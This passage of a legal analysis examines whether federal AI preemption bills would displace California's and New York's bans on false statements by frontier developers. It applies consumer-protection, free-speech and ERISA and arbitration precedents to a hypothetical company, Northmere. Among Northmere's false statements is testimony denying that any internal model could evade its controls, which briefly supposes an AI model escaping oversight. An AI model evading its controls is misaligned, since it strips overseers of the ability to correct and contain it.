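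### Northmere under ordinary law

Northmere's *marketing claim*, that it completed every required test, is the easiest of its three false statements to fit into existing law. The company made the claim to customers, on its website, about its own product. It had no reasonable grounds for the claim and so should have known it was false, which satisfies the False Advertising Law. A suit for common-law fraud would be harder, because a customer would have to prove that Northmere knew the claim was false or was reckless about its truth, and that relying on it caused a loss. That loss may be hard to prove if the model worked as expected.

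In New York, the attorney general would also have to show that the conduct was consumer-oriented, and Northmere sells to businesses. That need not defeat the claim, because the two union benefit funds won on this point in *Oswego*. The result would depend on how Northmere sells. If any business can sign up online on standard terms, the sales resemble the accounts the funds opened. If Northmere negotiates each contract with a few large buyers, the sales resemble those in a case reported in New York Appellate Digest's *General Business Law 349 Action Must Be Based Upon a Deceptive Act* (2014). The appellate court in that case upheld the dismissal of a section 349 claim because the seller had offered its retirement-plan service to school districts and not to the general public.

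A negotiated deal can count as consumer-oriented if ordinary people make choices based on it. *New York Court of Appeals Affirms GBL 349 and 350 Claims*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes a health insurance contract negotiated by sophisticated parties. Hundreds of thousands of employees and retirees could then select the plan from among several, and the court found the insurer's conduct consumer-oriented under both sections 349 and 350. On that reasoning, a chatbot that the public can choose from an app store would probably qualify, but one that a large employer buys for its staff might not, since the staff do not choose it.

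The *understated test result*, which reported 4 successes on biological-weapons tasks instead of 14, is a closer case. Northmere would say it published the transparency report because the law required it, not to sell anything. But SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a model card, a document about a model's abilities and limits that customers also read. The California court in *Kasky* held that speech aimed mainly at buyers stays commercial even if the company also wants to influence lenders, investors or lawmakers. Here compliance might be the main purpose and sales secondary, and a court would need evidence that Northmere expected the report to help sales.

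The other difficulty is showing that the statement was material. A firm that uses the model to summarize invoices may not care what the model could teach a terrorist. Some customers would care, out of conscience or fear of association with a disaster, and the reasoning about Nike's factories helps the state here. Northmere probably violated California's ordinary deception law. The outcome is less certain in New York, because the state would have to persuade a court that the figure would have mattered to a reasonable consumer.

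Ordinary deception law largely does not reach the *testimony* to a legislative committee, in which the policy director denied that any internal model could evade its controls. Because the audience was legislators rather than consumers, New York's requirement of consumer-oriented conduct would almost certainly defeat a section 349 claim. Nobody relied on the statement to their financial loss, so there is no common-law fraud. The FTC acts against practices that mislead consumers, and its policy statement on advertising formats (FTC 2016) is confined to commercial speech that the agency has authority to regulate.

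If Northmere posted the director's words on its product page, or sent them to technology reporters in the hope that customers would read them, they might well meet the *Kasky* test, since the court counted reporters who are likely to repeat a message to buyers as a commercial audience. The state's case would then rest on Northmere's repetition of the words, though, and ordinary deception law would still not cover the original testimony.

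### Lies outside commerce

Free-speech doctrine makes this gap harder to close. The Supreme Court addressed bans on lying in general terms in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), reprinted by FindLaw, when it struck down the Stolen Valor Act by six votes to three. The Act made it a crime to claim a military decoration falsely. Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water district board, had falsely introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor.

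Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's argument that false statements as such have no constitutional protection. Earlier decisions had denied protection to falsehoods that involved some other harm, as in fraud and defamation. The Stolen Valor Act applied to a lie told at any time, to any person, whether or not the speaker gained from it. Kennedy wrote that the government may still restrict lies told to obtain money or other valuable things. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test but reached the same result. He reasoned that laws against falsehood usually contain limits, such as requiring proof of specific harm to identifiable victims, and that Congress could have written a narrower statute.

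Ordinary deception law easily passes both tests because it is confined to commerce, where lies cost buyers money. The risk clause, like the Stolen Valor Act, forbids falsehoods about one subject in any setting. It is harsher in one respect, since a careless error can violate it, while Breyer read the Stolen Valor Act to punish only deliberate lies. Kennedy noted that the Constitution requires a knowing or reckless falsehood even in some fraud and defamation cases. A negligence standard is normal in an advertising statute, but it is much more open to challenge when the speech is a company's contribution to a political debate about AI.

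The state can respond that the risk clause carries civil penalties and no prison term, and covers only companies' statements about their own models and their management of the risk. A developer can usually check such statements against its own test logs. The clause also guards against mass death, a weightier interest than the honor of military medals. For testimony, the state can also point to the laws against perjury and lying to federal officials, which Kennedy's opinion left undisturbed, and argue that a legislature has good reason to demand the truth from a company it is deciding how to regulate.

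That last answer is probably California's best defense of the risk clause as applied to the testimony, but it would hurt the state in a dispute over preemption. Laws against perjury and lying to officials protect the workings of government. If California defended its ban on those grounds in a free-speech case, it would find it awkward to call the same application consumer protection. The federal statute on lying to officials also requires a knowing and willful lie, so the comparison would not cover the careless statements that the AI acts forbid.

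A court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading "statement" to mean one made in the course of business with customers. The provisions would then resemble the UCL and section 349, but the states could not penalize the testimony. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally weighs against such a narrow reading. California's severability clause preserves the act's valid applications as well as its valid provisions, so a court could instead reject the penalty for the testimony and uphold the one for the marketing claim. New York's clause mentions only the act's parts. A federal exception might also save some applications of a state provision and leave others preempted, depending on how Congress worded it.

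## Which state laws would the federal preemption proposals leave standing?

Most federal proposals on state AI law pair a clause that displaces some state laws with an exception that spares others. Both parts have changed a great deal since May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the earliest version, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. The three main bills before Congress in December 2026 would let states go further than federal law does. The older texts still matter because drafters borrow from one another and every pending bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

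### The 2025 moratorium

The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its 2025 budget bill. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have kept states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have enforced laws that made it easier to build or use AI.

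The main exception would have let a state impose a requirement on AI through a generally applicable law, provided that it imposed the requirement in the same manner on other systems with comparable functions. For example, a state that made every employer keep records of its screening software could have applied the rule to AI screening software too. The test compares one system with another, so it is hard to apply to a rule about what a company says. It is also hard to name a non-AI system with functions comparable to those of a frontier model. A separate exception covered provisions that carry criminal penalties, but it would not have helped California or New York because both states chose civil penalties.

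The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal policy institute, distinguishes a moratorium from preemption in the strict sense. Preemption replaces state statutes with federal ones, while a moratorium only pauses state authority and need not set a federal standard. The difference would matter little to a developer defending a lawsuit, because the state would lose either way while the pause lasted. It might matter more to the public, because the House text would have suspended any state ban on false statements about catastrophic risk without creating a federal one.

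Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reported that the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium because of concerns about the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions with little bearing on the budget out of budget bills. The new text required states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted funds from a federal broadband program. Such a condition does not by itself displace state law. A state that turned down the money could have kept enforcing its AI laws, and a developer there would probably have had no preemption defense.

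At the end of June 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and added to the exception. Their text spared the common law and generally applicable laws, including laws on unfair or deceptive acts or practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness. The phrase "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" is the closest any of the early texts came to describing the false-statement provisions, because it is the standard legal name for deception law.

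Two conditions in the compromise limited how much its reference to deception laws would have helped a state. The compromise listed these laws as an example of generally applicable laws, so a state might have had to show that its ban was general as well as that it concerned deception. The state law also could not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. A developer would have argued that a penalty of up to $1 million that only AI companies can incur is disproportionate by design, and the state would have replied that a requirement to be truthful imposes little burden.

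Blackburn abandoned the compromise almost immediately, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, so no court had to choose between those arguments.

### The White House's order and framework

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, does not itself override any state law, but it directs White House officials to recommend a federal statute that would. It says the recommendation should leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety, data-center infrastructure and a state's own purchase and use of AI. The list does not include consumer protection, although the order allows additions.

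The resulting legislative framework of March 2026 was more favorable to consumer law. The White House recommended that Congress let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. It also recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security.

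The recommendations have no legal force, but they combined two ideas that reappeared in later bills. They treated consumer protection as a kind of general law, as the Blackburn–Cruz text had already done, and they distinguished developing AI, which the federal government would regulate, from using it, which states could regulate.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. Its preemption clause, section 121, was much narrower than the moratorium. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (quoted in Roll Call) and expired after three years. During that time, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, states could not establish, continue in effect or enforce such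 laws.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would have left in place laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws that regulate the use or deployment of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the deployment exception also covered the distribution and offering of AI products, and that states would have kept any authority the draft gave them.

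Much would have depended on whether a law regulated development or deployment. In the Forum's chatbot example, a state rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but a rule that made companies change how they train or test a model before release might not have. A false statement can involve both. Northmere, the hypothetical developer, made its marketing claim while offering a finished product, but the claim was about tests that were part of development.

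Published accounts disagree about whether the draft would have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In a document accompanying the draft, Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the resulting federal standards. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the draft would not override California's and Illinois's laws.

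The sponsors' account is the more credible of the two. They titled Section 121 "Federalization of State Laws Regulating AI Model Development," which matches exactly what Trahan's office described. Outside lawyers read the draft the same way, though more cautiously. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could preempt all three frontier laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect those laws most.

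The sponsors were describing whole acts, however, and an act can lose some of its provisions and keep others. A duty to write and follow a frontier AI framework plainly regulates how a company develops its models, but it is less obvious that a ban on lying about the framework does. Trahan's office also listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, among the laws that the draft would preempt. The sponsors therefore regarded at least one disclosure rule as a rule about development, which may indicate how they would have seen a ban on false statements. A state could answer that AB 2013 requires companies to publish information, while a ban on false statements does not.

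Critics of the draft objected mainly to its preemption of state law. Roll Call quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and keep states from dealing with new harms. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but concluded that, as written, its "sweeping" preemption would make it do more harm than good.

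### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the AI-safety part of the draft with a new bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill on July 23, 2026, with six sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day, and lists no later action as of early September.

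The text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), no longer mentions laws that regulate development. Section 9 instead forbids states to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- *risk transparency*, meaning a developer's disclosure of information about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk;
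- *third-party auditing*, meaning assessment or certification of a developer's safety work by an outsider;
- *incident reporting*, meaning a developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents.

In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors described this version of the bill as the product of seven weeks of feedback and said they had reworked it "to narrow its preemption of state law." That is accurate for state AI law as a whole. For instance, section 9 probably doesn't preempt California's training-data law, because the summaries that law requires have no necessary connection to catastrophic risk.

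The change may have had the opposite effect on the false-statement provisions. Under the June text, a state could argue that its ban concerned speech, not development. The July text expressly covers a developer's disclosures about its safety policies, test results and models' capabilities, whether made to a state, a member of the public or anyone else. All three of Northmere's false statements concern these subjects. The marketing claim was about its testing procedures, the transparency report understated a test result, and the testimony to a legislative committee addressed whether its models could evade control. The definition also does not distinguish legally required disclosures from voluntary ones.

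That leaves the words "new substantive obligations." A developer would argue that a ban on misleading disclosures is an obligation about disclosure. A state would argue that the ban adds nothing new, because businesses already have a general duty not to deceive. The state's argument is stronger for Northmere's marketing claim than for the testimony, because ordinary deception law probably covers the marketing claim and probably does not cover the testimony.

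"New" could also refer to state laws enacted after the federal one, or to obligations that go beyond the federal requirements. A commentary by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, seems to adopt the first meaning, because it describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws." If that were right, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive simply because they were enacted first.

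The sponsors evidently meant the clause to reach existing laws as well as new ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" that the clause targets. The bill also bars states from both adopting and enforcing the laws it covers. But the summary is not part of the statute, and a court that followed the Supreme Court's approach in *Franklin* would begin with the plain wording. The meaning of "new" in that wording is unclear, and a state defending an older law would rely on the ambiguity.

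Section 9 has four exceptions. States could still:

- adopt or enforce generally applicable requirements "that do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- regulate the use or deployment of AI by deployers (companies that put a model to use) and by users;
- protect minors from harms that arise from the use of AI;
- set rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The first of these has a condition that the June draft lacked. A law must be generally applicable and must also not target AI developers. Those phrases may state the same requirement, but courts usually try to give each phrase in a statute its own effect.

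The deployment exception lets states regulate deployers and users through "consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal, or privacy laws." It covers a consumer-protection law only if the law regulates deployers or users and puts no substantive obligations on developers regarding a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A statute about deceptive AI dating profiles would fit easily, but at first sight SB 53's false-statement ban does not, because it binds developers.

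But companies that train frontier models usually sell them too, which complicates this reading. The bill's definition of a developer leaves out any company that is *solely* a deployer, so a company that does both is a developer. If Northmere, which trains its model and sells access to it, misleads a customer about the finished product, California could say that it is regulating Northmere as a deployer. Northmere would answer that the false claim was about its evaluation of the model, a subject the exception expressly excludes.

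Section 9 lacks some of the protections from June. It has no expiry date and does not mention common-law remedies, although these might qualify as generally applicable requirements. Its exceptions also limit only the effect of "this section." As in *Geier*, a state law that section 9 spared could therefore still conflict with another part of the act, such as the federal disclosure rules.

Even supporters worried about timing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, praised the bill in the sponsors' collection of endorsements but wanted assurance that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Section 9 contains no delay of its own, and a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. A state might therefore be unable to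 enforce its rules on frameworks for some months before the detailed federal ones existed.

### Bills that set a floor

By late autumn, the leading proposals no longer sought to displace stronger state laws. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to her press release as reprinted by Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat,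 introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3.

The next day, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, which they called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, and the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

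None of these bills is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte, who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one, though Trahan has said that she and Obernolte are still talking. Two different bills therefore share the name, so readers have to check which one a claim about the FRONTIER Act preempting SB 53 refers to. The July version would let states enforce their frontier laws only under its exceptions, while the revised version would leave in place any state frontier laws that are stronger than the federal rules.

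Sponsors may well return to broader preemption. Obernolte has not endorsed the change, and the companies that wanted a single national rule still want one. If a future bill combines a federal safety regime with limits on the states, its drafters will probably start from the language of the 2025 and 2026 proposals.

### Four types of exception

The exceptions in these proposals fall into four types, according to what a court would have to examine: whom the state law binds (*by generality*), which field of law it belongs to (*by kind of law*), what the state is regulating (*by activity*), or how the state rule compares with the federal one (*for stricter state law*). Most of the proposals use more than one type.

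| Proposal | By generality | By kind of law | By activity | For stricter state law | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | General laws that treat comparable systems in the same manner | Provisions with criminal penalties | Laws that facilitate AI | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Blackburn–Cruz text, June 2025 | General laws that do not burden AI unduly | Deception, child safety and likeness laws, as examples of general laws; common law | Laws that facilitate AI | None | Abandoned |
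| White House framework, March 2026 | General laws | Child-protection, fraud and consumer laws, as examples of general laws | A state's own use of AI | None | Recommendation only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | General laws | Common-law remedies | Use, distribution and offering of AI | None | Draft, replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General laws that do not target AI developers | Laws protecting minors | Use or deployment by deployers and users; a state's own use of AI | None | Introduced as H.R. 9925; no vote |
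| Revised FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, late 2026 | Not needed for stronger laws | Not needed for stronger laws | Not needed for stronger laws | Stronger state laws stand | Summary published; discussion draft; introduced |

Under an exception for generally applicable laws, the issue is whether a ban on false statements that binds only frontier developers can count as general because everyone in trade has a similar duty not to deceive. The House text compared how a law treats different systems, the June draft simply referred to laws of general applicability, and the July bill excluded laws that target developers. Whether a state wins might therefore depend on which wording is adopted.

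If a proposal exempts certain kinds of state law, a court has to decide which kind a statute is, and the proposals give it little guidance. The court could look at the statute's title, its purpose, or the conduct it prohibits. SB 53's title is about transparency and its purpose is mostly public safety, but its false-statement ban prohibits deception. The court would also have to decide whether to classify the whole act or only that provision. The word "requirement" in the July bill favors classifying each duty separately, since a single act can contain many requirements.

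The Blackburn–Cruz text and the White House framework both name consumer protection or deception as examples of generally applicable law, so a law against deception that is not generally applicable might fall outside the exception. If Congress instead wrote "generally applicable laws *and* consumer-protection laws," a state could rely on either category. This difference in wording could determine whether the false-statement provisions survive.

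If an exception is defined by activity, its application depends on which activity the false-statement provisions regulate. They might regulate model development, since the statements concern tests and safeguards that a company puts in place while building a model. They might regulate sales, since customers hear some of the statements. They might also regulate speech, which the proposals do not mention as a separate activity. The answer could differ from one statement to the next. For example, Northmere's testimony about a model that it used only internally has no connection with a sale.

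Where Congress preserves stricter state laws, a court has to compare the ban with its federal counterpart, but it need not decide whether the ban is general or belongs to consumer protection. That comparison can be easier for some subjects than for others. Under the Clean Air Act, which the Center for American Progress recommends as a model, federal standards set a baseline and states may adopt stronger protections. Pollution limits are amounts, so a court can usually tell which of two is stricter.

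A state ban on false statements might cover more statements than the federal rule, including careless ones and those made outside official filings, but carry a lower maximum penalty. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have punished a material misrepresentation in one type of federal report with up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation for a false statement made anywhere. Congress would have to specify whether courts should compare state and federal law provision by provision or as whole systems, and how to treat a state rule that is stricter in one respect and more lenient in another.

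## Can a law that applies only to AI developers count as generally applicable?

Lawyers can read "generally applicable" in two ways. On the *coverage reading*, a law is general only if its scope does not single out AI. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is general in this sense because it binds bakeries as well as AI laboratories. On the *duty reading*, a law is general if it enforces a duty that everybody already owes, even if the legislature wrote it for one industry. Everyone in trade already has a duty not to deceive, so the false-statement provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be general on this reading even though they bind only frontier developers.

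Supreme Court decisions on other federal statutes mostly favor the coverage reading. They also show that, depending on a few words in the exception, a general law can be preempted while a specific one survives.

### The Institute for Law & AI's commentary

In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) found very little agreement among experts about what “generally applicable” means in AI preemption. Bullock is certain only that it describes a law that does not single out or target AI. A court would therefore likely not treat SB 53 as generally applicable, because the act imposes new requirements specifically on AI companies, while a general law would affect them only incidentally, if at all.

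Other laws are harder to classify. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 forbids using any technology to copy an artist's voice without authorization. It does not mention AI, but Tennessee passed it because AI had made voice cloning much more accurate. Some older laws have nothing to do with AI but burden it more than other technologies. Bullock expects courts to disagree about such laws if Congress ever enacts the exception, and found no decision that does much to clarify what "generally applicable" means for AI. Cases about other subjects can therefore only suggest how a court would rule.

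The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, took a similar view of the moratorium that the House passed in 2025. It did not think the text was meant to affect neutral laws that treat AI and other systems alike, such as deception statutes. But the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an opposition paper on the committee's website, argued that the exception would save nothing, because the bill defined AI so broadly that no comparable non-AI system could exist. On that view, the moratorium could have blocked even an ordinary fraud suit involving AI. Kelley Drye's reading is more natural, since courts are reluctant to read an exception as having no effect.

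Bullock's conclusion concerns SB 53 as a whole and rests on the reasoning that its requirements are new and fall specifically on AI companies. Both are true of the duty to publish a frontier AI framework. The ban on false statements also falls specifically on AI companies, but it is only partly new. Existing deception law already prohibited Northmere, the hypothetical developer, from falsely telling customers that it had run every test in its framework, but that law probably did not apply when Northmere's policy director misled a legislative committee.

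Looking at the ban alone would therefore weaken only one of Bullock's two reasons, because the ban would still bind the same parties. Some exceptions might not allow the ban to be judged separately from the rest of the act. The July FRONTIER Act's word "requirements" supports judging it separately, but the House moratorium spared a requirement only if a state imposed it "under a generally applicable law," which suggests looking at the statute as a whole.

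### Garnishment and arbitration

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mackey v. Lanier Collection Agency & Service, Inc.* (1988) involved a general law and a specific law on the same subject. A collection agency had won judgments against 23 workers and wanted to collect from their vacation benefit plan. Georgia's general garnishment statute let a creditor take money that a third party owed to the debtor. A separate Georgia provision protected benefits from garnishment if they came from a plan covered by the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefit plans. ERISA preempts state laws that "relate to" those plans.

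The Court held, five to four, that ERISA preempted the special provision but not the general statute. The special provision protected workers, which is also one of ERISA's aims, but the Court wrote that legislative "good intentions" could not save it. Its express reference to ERISA plans was enough for preemption. The general statute survived even though it burdened the plans, whose trustees had to answer a summons and hand over money they would otherwise have paid to workers.

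California could try to distinguish this case by arguing that Georgia treated ERISA plans differently from other benefit plans, whereas SB 53 holds AI developers to roughly the same requirements as everyone else. But the U.S. Supreme Court's later decision in *California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement v. Dillingham* (1997) leaves little room for that distinction. The Court explained that a state law makes a forbidden reference to ERISA plans if it acts "immediately and exclusively" on them, or if their existence is essential to its operation. With frontier developers in place of benefit plans, the false-statement provisions fit both descriptions, because they bind only those developers and would have nothing to govern without frontier models.

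The comparison is still only an analogy, because the Court was interpreting the words "relate to." The garnishment statute also did not escape preemption merely because it was general. The Court said that ERISA can preempt laws that never mention benefit plans, and it relied on the fact that ERISA allows suits against plans but provides no way to collect the judgments.

Arbitration law is a closer comparison because its exception does depend on generality. The Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that would undo "any contract." In *Doctor's Associates, Inc. v. Casarotto* (1996), a Subway franchise contract had an arbitration clause in ordinary type on page nine, but Montana enforced such clauses only if the first page announced them in underlined capitals. The U.S. Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the federal act preempted Montana's rule.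 States could still use "generally applicable contract defenses, such as fraud, duress, or unconscionability," but they could not impose a special notice requirement on arbitration alone.

Montana's rule did not prohibit arbitration, and the state's highest court had upheld it because it only ensured that people knew what they were signing. California could similarly defend SB 53's ban on false statements as a modest rule that keeps the public accurately informed. That defense failed for Montana because the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the rule applied to contracts generally, not whether it was reasonable.

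In *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the point to a rule made by judges. Kentucky's highest court had held that an agent could sign away someone's right to a court and jury only if the power of attorney expressly allowed it. The justices rejected the rule seven to one, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case. In a passage quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Confirms Federal Arbitration Act’s Broad Preemption of State Law*, they called the rule "too tailor-made to arbitration agreements" because it put unusual barriers in the way of those agreements based on their defining trait, the surrender of a court and jury.

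*Kindred* may help with the laws that Bullock finds hard to classify, because a court could ask whether a law that avoids the words "artificial intelligence" still burdens AI by targeting one of its defining traits. Tennessee could fairly answer that the ELVIS Act does not, since other technologies can copy a voice. California could not make SB 53 generally applicable by deleting the words "foundation model" and keeping the computing threshold, because only very large AI models meet that threshold.

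### General laws can fail too

Federal law can preempt even an entirely general state law if the federal statute does not exempt general laws. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter's design and label. The federal medical device statute forbids states to maintain any safety requirement "with respect to a device" that differs from or adds to federal requirements.

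Riegel and his wife sued under New York's ordinary law of negligence and defective products. They argued that duties owed by the makers of all products were not requirements with respect to devices. Eight justices disagreed, and the Court held that nothing in the text confined preemption to state rules that apply only to devices. In the 2026 weedkiller case *Durnell*, a federal clause about labels likewise preempted a general duty to warn.

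The Riegels also relied on an FDA regulation that exempts some state rules from preemption. It covers requirements "of general applicability" whose purpose extends to other products, such as electrical codes, and rules on unfair trade practices that "are not limited to devices." The FDA told the Court that the exemption covers rules that affect devices only incidentally, and that ordinary tort duties regulate a device directly. The Court found this "less than compelling," because electrical codes and trade-practice law could also be said to regulate devices directly. But it concluded that the regulation added only confusion, and it decided the case without settling what the regulation meant.

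Bullock's definition also uses the word "incidentally," so the same difficulty could arise under an AI statute. A developer might concede that the UCL is a general law and then argue that a UCL suit about its safety testing regulates AI directly. Congress could prevent that dispute by writing a clear exception into the AI statute itself, which it did not do in the device statute.

The wording of the FDA regulation also counts against the false-statement provisions. The regulation is meant to leave unfair trade practices to the states, but it exempts only rules that apply beyond devices. A state ban on false statements by pacemaker manufacturers alone would not be exempt, even if it closely followed ordinary deception law. SB 53's ban is similar because it applies only to AI developers.

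### An exception that saves only specific laws

ERISA's exception works in the opposite direction. It saves state laws that regulate insurance, so a law has to be specific to insurance to escape preemption. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987), the insurer behind an employer's disability plan had repeatedly stopped and restarted benefits to Everate Dedeaux, a Mississippi worker with an injured back. Dedeaux sued under the state's bad-faith law, which lets a policyholder collect punitive damages from an insurer that refuses a claim without an arguable reason.

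The Court unanimously held that the exception did not save the suit. It reasoned that a law regulates insurance only if it is "specifically directed toward that industry." Mississippi's courts had come to associate the bad-faith rule with insurers, but it derived from general principles of contract and tort law. Early cases applying the rule involved a physician who broke a promise to attend a birth and a company that delivered the wrong sum of money.

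In *Kentucky Association of Health Plans, Inc. v. Miller* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court, again unanimous, held that the same exception saved a law specific to health insurers. The Kentucky law required them to admit to their networks any doctor or other provider who would accept their terms. The Court repeated that laws "of general application" do not qualify for the exception.

| Federal provision | General state law | Specific state law |
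|---|---|---|
| ERISA's clause on laws that "relate to" benefit plans | Georgia's garnishment statute survived | Georgia's protection for ERISA benefits fell |
| Federal Arbitration Act's exception for grounds that undo any contract | Fraud, duress and unconscionability remain available | Montana's notice rule and Kentucky's power-of-attorney rule fell |
| Medical-device statute's ban on added requirements | New York's negligence and product-defect rules fell | Not at issue |
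| ERISA's exception for laws that regulate insurance | Mississippi's bad-faith law fell | Kentucky's network requirement survived |

If Congress followed the insurance model and exempted state laws directed at frontier AI from preemption, SB 53's false-statement ban would benefit from its narrow coverage, but the UCL would need some other protection. No one has proposed exactly that, although the bills that preserve stronger state frontier laws would have a similar effect.

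*Miller* also held that a law aimed at insurers regulates insurance only if it substantially affects how insurers and their customers pool risk. The Court's example was a law making insurers pay their janitors twice the minimum wage, which would not regulate insurance. A state could similarly argue that a ban on false statements by AI companies does not regulate AI, because it does not require changes to any model.

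That argument is about the preemption clause, so a state that won on it would not need an exception. The argument would have been stronger against the June 2026 draft than against the July FRONTIER Act, which expressly covers risk disclosure.

### Can an old duty make a new law general?

A state defending the duty reading could begin with the defenses the Court approved in *Casarotto*, which include fraud. A rule against lying is about as general as a legal rule can be. On this argument, SB 53's ban only specifies how an existing duty applies to a new subject. It does not put AI developers on a worse footing than others, which was the defect in the Montana and Kentucky arbitration rules. A developer that has to tell the truth about its tests is in the same position as a carmaker or a drug company. SB 53 even excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, which the UCL does not.

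*Pilot Life* gives the argument some support because the Court classified the bad-faith rule by its roots in general law, even though people had come to think of it as an insurance rule. But the rule applied to any breach of contract, so the coverage reading explains the result equally well.

A better test is a rule that applies to one industry but derives from a general principle, like the one in the U.S. Supreme Court's *UNUM Life Insurance Co. of America v. Ward* (1999). Under that California rule, an insurer cannot reject a claim for being late unless the delay actually harmed the insurer. UNUM argued that ERISA preempted the rule because it did not regulate insurance and only applied to the industry a general principle that courts should avoid disproportionate forfeitures when they enforce contracts.

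The Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that the rule applied an old maxim against forfeiture, but the maxim left judges free to decide case by case, while the rule was mandatory for insurance contracts. UNUM had also found no California authority that applied the rule outside insurance. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Narrows ERISA Preemption Protection For Insured Employee Benefit Plans* reports that the Court distinguished *Pilot Life* because California's rule was "firmly applied to insurance contracts" rather than a general principle. The rule survived because ERISA's exception required a law specific to insurance. If the exception had required a generally applicable law, the state would have lost on the same reasoning.

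California has a better answer than the insured worker would have had. It can show that the rule against deceiving customers applies outside AI by citing the many cases in which the state punished other businesses for misleading them. But it would struggle to find similar cases, at least within deception law, about false statements made to a legislature or in a confidential report to an emergency office.

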